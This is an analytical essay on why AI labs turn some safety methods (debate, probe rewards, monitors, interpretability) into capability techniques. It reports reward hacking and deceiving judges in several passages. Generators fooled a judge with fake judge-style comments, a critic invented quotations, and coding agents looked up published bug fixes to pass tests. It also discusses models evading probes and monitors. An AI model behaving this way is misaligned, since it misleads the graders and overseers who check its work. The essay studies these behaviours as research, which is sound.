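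The Qwen team collected step-level feedback without extra labelling staff. Its engineers used a coding assistant in their daily work, and a language model judged from each of their replies whether they were satisfied with the assistant's previous step. After the opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since people tend to move on when the work is right. The team trained directly on these judgements rather than fitting a reward model to them, because it expected the model being trained to exploit a reward model. Results improved on five internal tests, by 13.3 percentage points on one.

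These replacements meet the cost condition better than human step labels did, but most of the original safety argument no longer applies to them. PRIME's step rewards come from outcomes, and the Qwen judge was given the conversations with the reasoning removed. Neither method checks whether people would endorse how the model reached its answer.

### Debate as a source of reward

In a debate, two models argue before a judge, whose verdict is the reward. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for a person to supervise systems that know more than the person does. The forum question *Alignment and capabilities* pointed out that debate also made image classification more accurate in the 2018 paper, so the method had a capability result from the start.

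Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The same model acted as the generator, which wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and as the critic, which attacked that solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes favoured the solution, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

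Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge by adding comments written to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less accurate.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
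| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the checking program. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate, but fell when the judge worked alone. This second result is more useful because a lab would not know when to stop training on a task that nobody can check.

Training took longer to reach peak performance because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep it stable, and because only half of each batch trained the generator. The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited its critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When the judge couldn't reason at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think debate will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the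 players.

A lab might get much of debate's benefit without training debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used debate only to label answers as right or wrong. Debate beat letting the model that wrote the answer argue alone in three of five model pairings. In those three, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, so training would reward fewer mistakes. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked what the critic said. One critique gave nearly all the improvement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. This simpler version resembles the self-critique that OpenAI studied in 2022.

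Google DeepMind has disclosed an experiment with debate, but the paper doesn't report using the method to train a released model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says that developers use self-play, a related method, mainly to generate training data rather than as a continuing way to align models.

Debate offers a test of the hypothesis, but the result is still unknown. If the hypothesis is right, labs should prefer a program wherever one can check the answer, because it is cheaper and led to higher accuracy. They should adopt debate first for work such as open-ended research or summaries of long agent transcripts, provided that debate keeps the judge accurate there. If debate did so at a reasonable cost and labs still ignored it, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

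### Is the hypothesis a tautology?

Labs improve models largely by training them on signals, so it is unsurprising that the methods they absorb supply good ones. The third condition, that the score is higher when users benefit, is even less informative because it nearly restates labs' reason for absorbing a method, which is that it makes models more useful.

The conditions on cost and validity are less circular, because researchers can measure both before any lab decides what to adopt. They can calculate what a score costs to produce and, on tasks with known answers, check whether accuracy keeps rising as the score rises. The hypothesis can also be wrong, as the KL penalty shows. A more serious weakness is that the conditions were written after most of the outcomes were known, and a small set of cases is easy to fit.

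The hypothesis does rule out two simpler views. Labs don't absorb every method they can optimise, since they haven't absorbed impact measures or cost limits. They also don't absorb every method that improves results in an experiment, since DeepSeek chose answer checks over process reward models, which had improved results.

That second case suggests correcting the cost condition so that a score has to be cheap compared with whatever else could train the model on the same task. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that an alignment method still imposes a tax if the same money would buy more capability elsewhere. The post's defenders replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. Both can be right, because the same method can fail in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and succeed on tasks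 where no program can.

### Changing a method's form

If the conditions matter, changing how a lab uses a method should change whether the lab absorbs it. Impact measures are a partial example. The general penalty fails the conditions on cost and user benefit. OpenAI's narrow reward for leaving a user's edits alone meets both, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.3-Codex.

It isn't yet clear whether labs will absorb probes. Google's misuse probes don't improve Gemini's answers, but Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward a model for correcting false claims. The hypothesis predicts that labs will absorb probes as a source of reward if the reward stays valid in larger models and longer training, and will keep treating misuse probes as a burden.

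The strongest evidence is a monitor that the Qwen team built and used to penalise coding agents during training. The team found that some agents passed their tests by looking up the published fix for a bug. Attempts that retrieved a solution this way succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so training was rewarding the shortcut. The monitor reads an agent's commands, network use and file edits, and the team penalised the agent when these matched a known shortcut. Another model regularly reviewed new attempts for shortcuts the monitor had missed.

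| Average over three coding tests | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Solved with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All tasks that passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, so a lab interested only in test scores would have left the monitor out, but one that wanted an agent able to fix bugs nobody had fixed before would have kept it, regardless of the lab's views on safety.

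The monitor that supplied the penalty also decided which solutions counted as clean, so a shortcut it couldn't recognise would be counted as honest work in the table. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and that developers have to keep rebuilding their checks. A lab that turns its monitor into a reward therefore still needs a separate, held-out detector to find out whether the agent has stopped cheating.

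## Do engineering readiness or lab incentives explain the difference better?

A lab can leave a method unused even when it supplies a good training signal, because the method doesn't fit the lab's training systems or because the lab would gain too little from it. Rewards from probes are a useful case for comparing these explanations. They have worked on small models, but no lab has reported training a frontier model with them, and researchers disagree about whether engineering is the obstacle.

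### How hard is it to train on a probe?

Neel Nanda argued in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026) that using internals would be a "massive pain" in frontier labs' highly optimised training systems. One commenter couldn't see why, since a lab could apply a probe to the activations and add its score to the reward. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". The commenter replied that the changes would take a few days at most and would be unlikely to break anything else, because a probe uses little memory and compute.

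The two sides were partly discussing different things. A large reinforcement learning run has a generator, which samples outputs, and a trainer, which updates the parameters. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) is about the difficulty of keeping the two at the same pace. The work a probe adds depends on where in this system engineers attach it.

A lab could run the probe inside the generator while it samples. Google and Anthropic already run probes this way when they serve models to customers. Goodfire staff described probes that add almost no delay on the podcast Latent Space, though the company sells such tools.

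Another option is a second pass, in which a copy of the model reads each finished output. By a common rule of thumb, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations for every token it generates or reads, and $6N$ for every token it trains on. Sampling and training together take $8N$ per token, so a second pass adds a quarter. A lab that uses a KL penalty could avoid most of that, because it already runs a frozen reference model over every output to calculate the penalty, and a probe could read its activations from the same pass. Goodfire also ran its reward probes on a frozen copy, and put the cost of about 360 training steps at roughly $2,500, somewhat below the estimate in its paper.

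Retraining the probe during the run takes more work. Engineers have to collect activations from the newest outputs, get labels for them, fit a new probe and swap it in. If one layer's activation has 8,000 two-byte numbers for each token, a 100,000-token agent transcript produces 1.6 gigabytes for that layer alone. A fixed probe scores these activations immediately, but to retrain it, engineers must store them or compute them again.

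The remaining variants change the trainer itself. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* distinguishes training that differentiates through a probe from training that only uses the probe's score as a reward. The post uses this distinction to judge the risk of evasion, but it also matters for engineering, because a separate program can calculate a reward, whereas gradients have to pass through the trainer's own code.

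| Variant | What engineers have to add | Who is probably right |
|---|---|---|
| Second pass over finished outputs | A reading pass that exposes activations | The commenter |
| Probe during sampling | A probe inside the generator | The commenter, at labs that already serve models with probes |
| Regular retraining of the probe | Fresh activations, labels and a replacement probe during the run | Nanda, mainly because of the labels |
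| Differentiating through the probe, or altering activations | Changes to the trainer's calculations | Nanda |

The estimate of a few days is probably more realistic for writing the code than for making sure it can be trusted. Goodfire trained a model with 12 billion parameters, and its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* says frontier models are harder to work with because they are much bigger, reason over many steps, call tools and often have mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only part of the network. Nanda also pointed out that training is delicate and mistakes are very expensive, so engineers have good reason to resist added complexity. But Anthropic regularly checked internal features while training Claude Mythos Preview, so at least one lab can already read activations during a frontier training run.

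### Readiness usually follows demand

Nanda expected labs to train on internals only if the gains were large and there was "serious political will". He also thought a frontier lab could work out the method itself if it were motivated enough. On this account, the engineering is missing because no lab has wanted the method enough to develop it.

With RLHF, the incentive came before the engineering. In 2017 nobody had a system ready for training a chatbot with it, and OpenAI built one because it wanted the result. By contrast, constrained reinforcement learning stayed marginal for language models even though OpenAI published working code in 2019 and the rule that adjusts the penalty weight fits on one line.

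Readiness does help explain how widely a method is used. Anthropic extended its classifiers to more subjects after they needed less compute, and its method for describing activations in text still takes too much compute to monitor training on a large scale. Impact measures are held up by research problems that better training systems would not solve, such as defining what "doing nothing" means for a coding agent.

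Labs may also gain little from probes on the tasks where they have the best rewards. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* showed that a simple check of the output can catch crude cheating as well as a probe does. But labs could still want probes for disguised cheating.

Goodfire's public statements are some evidence that demand from frontier labs is weak. Its *Intentional Design* proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of data. But in a discussion on *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, Goodfire said it did not see its techniques being used to train frontier models. One participant was only partly persuaded and asked how else the company could become profitable. Nanda counted about five potential customers among frontier developers and doubted any would pay much more than $25 million, since a lab could repeat the research itself. A lab that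 wanted the method might therefore build it privately, so the lack of customers is only limited evidence of weak demand.

### Safety methods that pay for themselves

*The case for a negative alignment tax* proposed techniques that make a system both safer and more capable. This goes beyond the usual best case, a tax of zero, in which a safe system has no disadvantage compared with an unsafe one. Supporters of the idea don't expect anyone to stop the enormous financial pressure to build more powerful AI. They argue that a safety method that depends on restraint will fail wherever a developer lacks it. But if the method makes a better product, even a developer who cares only about money has to use it to keep up.

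Supporters compare this with solar power, whose price fell from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 after decades of research and investment. Buyers no longer needed to care about the climate to choose it. The comparison suggests that high cost today is a poor reason to abandon an alignment method, because the method could become competitive later.

Adam Gleave, who worked on the lie-detector experiments, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) pointed out that a growing number of developers in several countries now make capable models. People who want to misuse AI will choose the least protected model, so protecting only the best ones isn't enough. Without widespread international regulation, he wanted researchers to develop safety techniques so good that everyone would choose to use them. No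 law requires RLHF, he said, but a developer who didn't use it would be at a disadvantage.

Lab incentives explain the adoption of RLHF, and of OpenAI's reward for leaving a user's edits alone, better than engineering readiness does. They also predict the weak uptake of cost limits and impact measures. However, commercial demand doesn't guarantee that a method solves the problem. Gleave noted that companies have tried hard to stop coding agents from cheating on tests, because cheating makes the agents less useful, but his own engineers still often encountered it.

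Demand also depends on what buyers can see. Gleave thought that many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it didn't lie about having finished a task, but they have no easy way to compare models on this. Until they do, labs may have too little commercial reason to adopt methods their customers would prefer.

### Useful but not necessarily safe

Critics of the negative-tax argument questioned its main evidence, that GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than the base model OpenAI trained it from. One replied that the two measures overlap, since a model that doesn't follow instructions scores badly on both. A better test would check whether alignment training had removed any skills. For example, the base model might write better code than the trained one in the rare cases when it does follow instructions.

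Another critic argued that RLHF hides failures. People can penalise only the behaviour they recognise as bad, so a trained model looks better aligned even if it still causes harm that nobody notices. Everyone may then worry less about an unsolved problem. Defenders conceded that RLHF is imperfect and probably won't be enough for much more powerful systems, but replied that models without it would also be dangerous because they would tell anyone who asked how to make weapons.

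Even if alignment methods improve products on average, labs may still leave out one that is necessary for safety. Suppose that nine out of ten methods improve a product, but preventing a catastrophe requires the tenth, which makes the product slower and more expensive. The average method would have a negative alignment tax, but a system with all ten would still cost more than one without the tenth. Market forces would lead labs to adopt the nine and leave out the tenth.

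These objections show why adoption is a poor measure of safety, but they don't undermine incentives as an explanation of what labs adopt. The weakness of that explanation is that "incentive" can be defined broadly enough to fit almost any outcome. When labs pay for classifiers that annoy customers, for example, someone can always attribute this afterwards to lawsuits, regulation or reputation. The explanation is more informative if the only incentive it counts is a better product. But then it doesn't explain why labs adopt methods that have only downsides for the product. It also doesn't explain why they haven't adopted eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), since they would have welcomed a working method.

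### Would labs have developed RLHF anyway?

If demand was strong enough, labs would have developed RLHF without safety research. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, has defended his work on these grounds. He had talked to people at OpenAI before starting on RLHF, and considered it completely implausible that nobody would have thought of applying reinforcement learning to language models.

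He also thought RLHF made little difference to revenue at the time he was writing. Imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and engineers had other ways to fix obvious problems. RLHF would become more valuable later, but by then more people would have had reasons to develop it. Since safety researchers were few and were not trying to speed up AI, he expected their accidental contribution to be a small part of total progress.

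A critic answered that, by this argument, Christiano's work was neutral at best, and that it was harmful if the argument was wrong. Christiano rejected both conclusions. He replied that most research has its effect by making something happen sooner or differently, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

The earlier history partly supports Christiano. Akrour and colleagues had developed methods for learning from human preferences years before, and Jaques and colleagues had combined reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to generate melodies and molecules. InstructGPT far outperformed GPT-3, but OpenAI had also trained it to imitate contractors' answers, so we can't tell from its lead how much reinforcement learning mattered to the product. Christiano has a personal stake in the question, though, and he acknowledged that people tend to underestimate the risks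 of their own work.

His argument strengthens the case for incentives, since it implies that commercial demand would have produced RLHF no matter who invented it. It also makes RLHF's success weak evidence that safety research greatly increased capabilities. The research probably led to RLHF sooner, but nobody has measured how much sooner.

### The same people backed methods with different outcomes

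Perhaps labs adopted the methods that influential employees happened to favour. The 2016 agenda is a rough test of this, because several people who wrote it later had the power to promote their ideas. Dario Amodei co-wrote the agenda and the 2017 paper on human preferences, and now runs Anthropic. Chris Olah, who also co-wrote the agenda, led Anthropic's interpretability team, according to labindex's *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

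Interpretability therefore had a powerful sponsor at a leading lab in Amodei, who also argued for it publicly in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Olah's team extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and changed its behaviour by turning up individual features. Even so, RLHF became routine years before interpretability had any regular role in training. Constrained reinforcement learning, which Amodei had also co-written the case for, was adopted even less.

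People with the same interests, some of them at the same company, backed methods that had very different outcomes, so their support can't explain which method became a capability technique. OpenAI also kept developing RLHF after Christiano and Amodei, two of its early supporters there, had left. A method that improves the product probably doesn't need committed supporters for long.

Influential staff may matter more for methods that don't earn back what labs spend on them. Anthropic has published unusually extensive interpretability audits, and Olah's presence is a plausible reason. But Anthropic also presents itself as a company focused on safety, so we can't tell from this one example how much was due to him and how much to the company.

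### Sixteen cases and too many explanations

The previous section compared 16 methods on four conditions. If each condition is either met or not met, there are 16 combinations, as many as there are methods. With so few cases, a determined analyst could find a pattern in almost any set of outcomes. The methods also aren't independent. For example, AI feedback grew out of RLHF and uses the same training loop, so its success adds less evidence than a separate invention's would.

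The causes also overlap. A method that produces a reliable score with few resources is easier to justify to managers, which brings in engineers, who then reduce the resources it needs. By the time outsiders notice the method, it has a good signal, a ready system and a commercial purpose, so it is hard to tell which came first.

Secrecy makes it hard to know which safety methods labs turned into capability techniques. Gleave observed that developers used to publish the core techniques for training language models but now keep many of them secret, along with the sizes of their models. Published successes are also easier to find than failed trials, so the comparison probably leaves out methods that labs tested and dropped without reporting.

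People can relabel a method as safety or capability work after the fact. In the discussion of Christiano's argument, one participant said that GPT itself had begun as an alignment strategy. Others replied that Google researchers doing ordinary language work had invented its underlying design and that OpenAI's work on pretraining had no connection with alignment. The participant who had defended the claim accepted the correction. If nobody had objected, GPT would have been wrongly counted as the most impressive example of a safety method absorbed into capability work. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a successful safety method can come to look like ordinary engineering.

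### Observations that would separate the explanations

Someone could test the readiness explanation by adding probe rewards to a widely used open training library, so that using them took a few lines of code. Nanda thought companies adapting open models would be more promising customers than frontier labs. If those companies still didn't use probe rewards on tasks where the rewards improved results, a lack of engineering work could not be the reason.

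A trusted public comparison of how often agents lie about finishing their work would test whether incentives explain the difference. It would give labs a new commercial reason to use existing honesty methods, while the methods and the engineering stayed the same. If labs then adopted those methods, that would show incentives had been the obstacle. If customers started paying more for reliable answers to questions nobody can check, and labs still had no ELK method to use, that would support the training-signal explanation.

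The influence of individuals would show up when they change jobs. If a method's main supporter moved between two labs with similar products, and the new lab adopted the method while the old one dropped it, personal influence would be the most likely cause. Researchers should publish their predictions for any of these tests before the labs act, so they can't adjust the explanation to fit the result.

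## Will interpretability be absorbed once it matures?

Interpretability is a useful test of these explanations because it is not yet clear whether labs will turn it into a capability technique. Labs use it to audit models and monitor misuse, but by December 2026 none had disclosed routinely using a model's internals to train a released model. People have been forecasting whether labs will do so since at least 2023.

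### The 2023 publication debate

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) asks whether publishing this research might speed up capabilities more than safety. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. People who understand a network better can often see how to improve it, and publication gives those ideas to everyone. But publication also lets other safety researchers check the work and build on it. Hobbhahn and Chan thought no single rule would suit every case, and suggested showing work with obvious capability uses to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

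The main example in this debate was H3, a network design that Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues described in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). H3 drew on Anthropic's research on induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to follow. Induction heads rely on attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. State-space models avoid these comparisons by carrying forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier text.

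Fu and colleagues tested state-space models on small tasks based on what induction heads do. The models were bad at recalling and comparing earlier tokens, so the team designed a layer called H3 that could do both. A small H3 model that kept two attention layers predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer.

That line of work did reach products. Dao later co-wrote Mamba (2023), which introduced another state-space design and also tested it on an induction-heads task. Companies such as AI21 then released models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

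It is hard to say how much of this depended on interpretability, because researchers were already improving state-space models and simple recall tests are older than the research on induction heads. The H3 team used an interpretability finding to help diagnose a weakness, but needed no interpretability tools to train the resulting model. A lab could use a finding this way without mentioning it in a system card.

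### Goodfire's bet on post-training

Goodfire has made the largest public bet that developers will use interpretability tools themselves. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to SVDaily. It plans to build a "model design environment", where customers could find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and retrain them.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) predicts that post-training will bring "the vast majority of the initial benefit". By then, pretraining has formed most of a model's internal concepts, so interpretability tools have more concepts to work with.

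The essay's example is a model that trains on maths solutions written in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire calculates how the example would push the model's activations during training. If $g_j$ is the gradient at token $j$, $d_i$ the direction of sparse autoencoder feature $i$ and $f_{ij}$ that feature's strength at token $j$, the example's effect on the feature is roughly

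$$a_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_{ij}\,d_i^\top g_j.$$

A large positive or negative value means the example bears strongly on that concept. A person, or a language model that follows a written constitution, could then keep the maths concept and discard the pirate concept.

Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the model learns to represent the same habit another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this, though so far they shape only relatively simple behaviours. It also concedes that an engineer could solve the pirate problem without interpretability, for instance by generating maths solutions in plain English. Goodfire claims that its approach has the advantage of working on each example as the model trains, with no additional data.

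Training on a model's internals could make them unreliable as a test. To address this, Goodfire suggests that a lab could train with tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and keep slower, more thorough ones for a single examination before release. Goodfire acknowledges that if all the tools rest on the same assumption about how models store concepts, a model that evades one may evade the others.

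### Forecasts about different things

Neel Nanda wrote in the same month that he would be "very surprised" to see frontier labs train on internals in the near future. He called the work a speculative, longer-term research bet. Ten months later, no lab had disclosed anything that contradicted him.

Dario Amodei set a different target in his 2025 essay on interpretability. He wanted the field to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027 because, he argued, nobody can rule out harmful behaviour in a system whose workings they can't see.

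Anthropic still looks some way from that goal. When it planted a hidden motive in a model, an auditor using Anthropic's newest tool found the motive at most 15% of the time. Progress toward detecting "most model problems" is also hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems.

Amodei's goal concerns diagnosis, so reaching it would not count as absorption. Success could even make absorption less likely, because a lab with a trustworthy test for deception would have more to lose by training against it.

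### Are most neurons already readable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claimed that interpretability researchers had been too pessimistic about what they could read in neural networks. He had worked on individual neurons at OpenAI, where researchers found many that each responded to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron, as long as they rarely occur together. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to separate those concepts.

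Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that the neurons were mostly readable all along. He calls the pattern behind this recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as evidence that neurons mix features arbitrarily. He now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its response. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

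Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, often with small offshoots. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active. Another 7% or so of poles have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit behind these estimates preliminary and has promised the technical results in a companion paper.

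The basic procedure is to look at what activates a pole and search for a single description that covers it. One neuron in a frontier model responded mainly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

This procedure can accept a description too easily. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who hopes the claim is right, makes up a neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, then links them by saying that Italy manufactures them all. Someone who has already seen the examples can find a link between almost any set of things. A description is more convincing if it predicts what else will activate the neuron. The V shape does reasonably well on this test, because the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face.

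Comparing these results with Cammarata's earlier work is difficult for the same reason. In 2023, his project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or about 5,200. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sample is large enough to give a margin of error of about four percentage points. But the 2023 project had a language model describe each neuron and then checked how well the description predicted the neuron's activity, which is a stricter test than having one main meaning. Part of the increase therefore comes from better tools and part from an easier test. The blogger thezvi warned against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, which would also compare two different models.

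Other interpretability researchers were less impressed than some of the essay's readers at OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda found the work interesting but thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of the examples still looked like mixtures. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Both comments appear in *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

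Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible, because someone can know what activates a neuron without knowing what the network does with it. Nanda has similarly argued that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a representation of socks.

Even gaps of 2% to 4% matter when a behaviour involves many neurons. If it depended on 20 randomly chosen poles, the chance that at least one was not yet understood would be 33% to 56%. Cammarata replies that understanding compounds, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. He agrees that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

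His strongest result on absorption comes from the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Engineers later changed the architecture of such models to help the deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, those changes made 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Work on capabilities had accidentally made a model more interpretable. If that holds for language models, labs may get interpretable networks without trying, though they would still need a reason to interpret them.

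### What would count, and what would bring it about?

Interpretability would count as absorbed if a lab reported that it routinely used a model's internals to reward outputs, choose training data or alter what the model learns from that data, and that it did this for models it released because it made them better. Audits and misuse monitoring would not count. Anthropic's feature checks on Claude Mythos Preview fall just short because, although they led the company to fix some faults in training, it ran them mainly to look for deception and other safety problems.

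The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Labs absorb interpretability when... | Likely first use | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | A reward based on internals trains a better model than a language-model grader does for the same money | Long factual answers and other work that is expensive to check | Labs ignore such a reward after it has worked on large models |
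| Engineering readiness | Common training software can read and label internals | Companies that adapt open models | The software is available and improves results, but few companies use it |
| Lab incentives | Customers will pay to fix a problem that ordinary training leaves | Agents that misreport their work, or leaks of private data | Labs adopt it for tasks where it makes no difference to customers |

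Rewards from internals already have an advantage on cost. In Goodfire's study of hallucinations, probes scored answers for about a ninetieth of what a larger model with web search would have cost. Suppose a score is right with probability $p$ and its errors are random. The strength of the signal from $N$ scores, relative to the noise, then grows roughly as

$$(2p-1)\sqrt{N}.$$

With 90 times as many scores for the same money, a probe that is right only 55% of the time could match a grader that is right 95% of the time. The real advantage is smaller because generating the extra answers also costs money.

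The bigger problem is that once a model learns to exploit a probe's errors, they are no longer random, and averaging more scores won't remove them. Reducing the compute needed to run probes even further would therefore do little to speed up absorption. Labs would need evidence that a probe's score remains valid over a long training run on a large model, which nobody has yet shown publicly.

Readiness could improve quickly if Cammarata is right, because engineers could read the neurons a model already has instead of training a sparse autoencoder for each new version. But Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that different parts of a network will need different tools. Several tools are harder to build into training software than one. The meaning of a model's parts can also change as it trains, and Goodfire describes keeping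 its tools up to date as perhaps its hardest problem. Even a full list of labelled neurons wouldn't supply a reward, since a label describes what a neuron responds to, not whether the answer is good. The list would be more useful for choosing what a model should learn from its data.

Customer demand has so far led to detectors. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses interpretability to spot personal data in text before the text reaches outside providers, according to the notes for the podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. This meets a business need but doesn't train a model. Goodfire's staff see post-training as their "first big wedge", where they would offer precise corrections for faults such as reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Labs already address these faults by fixing graders and training data. To win that work,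 Goodfire would have to find cases where correcting the data is harder than it was in the pirate example.
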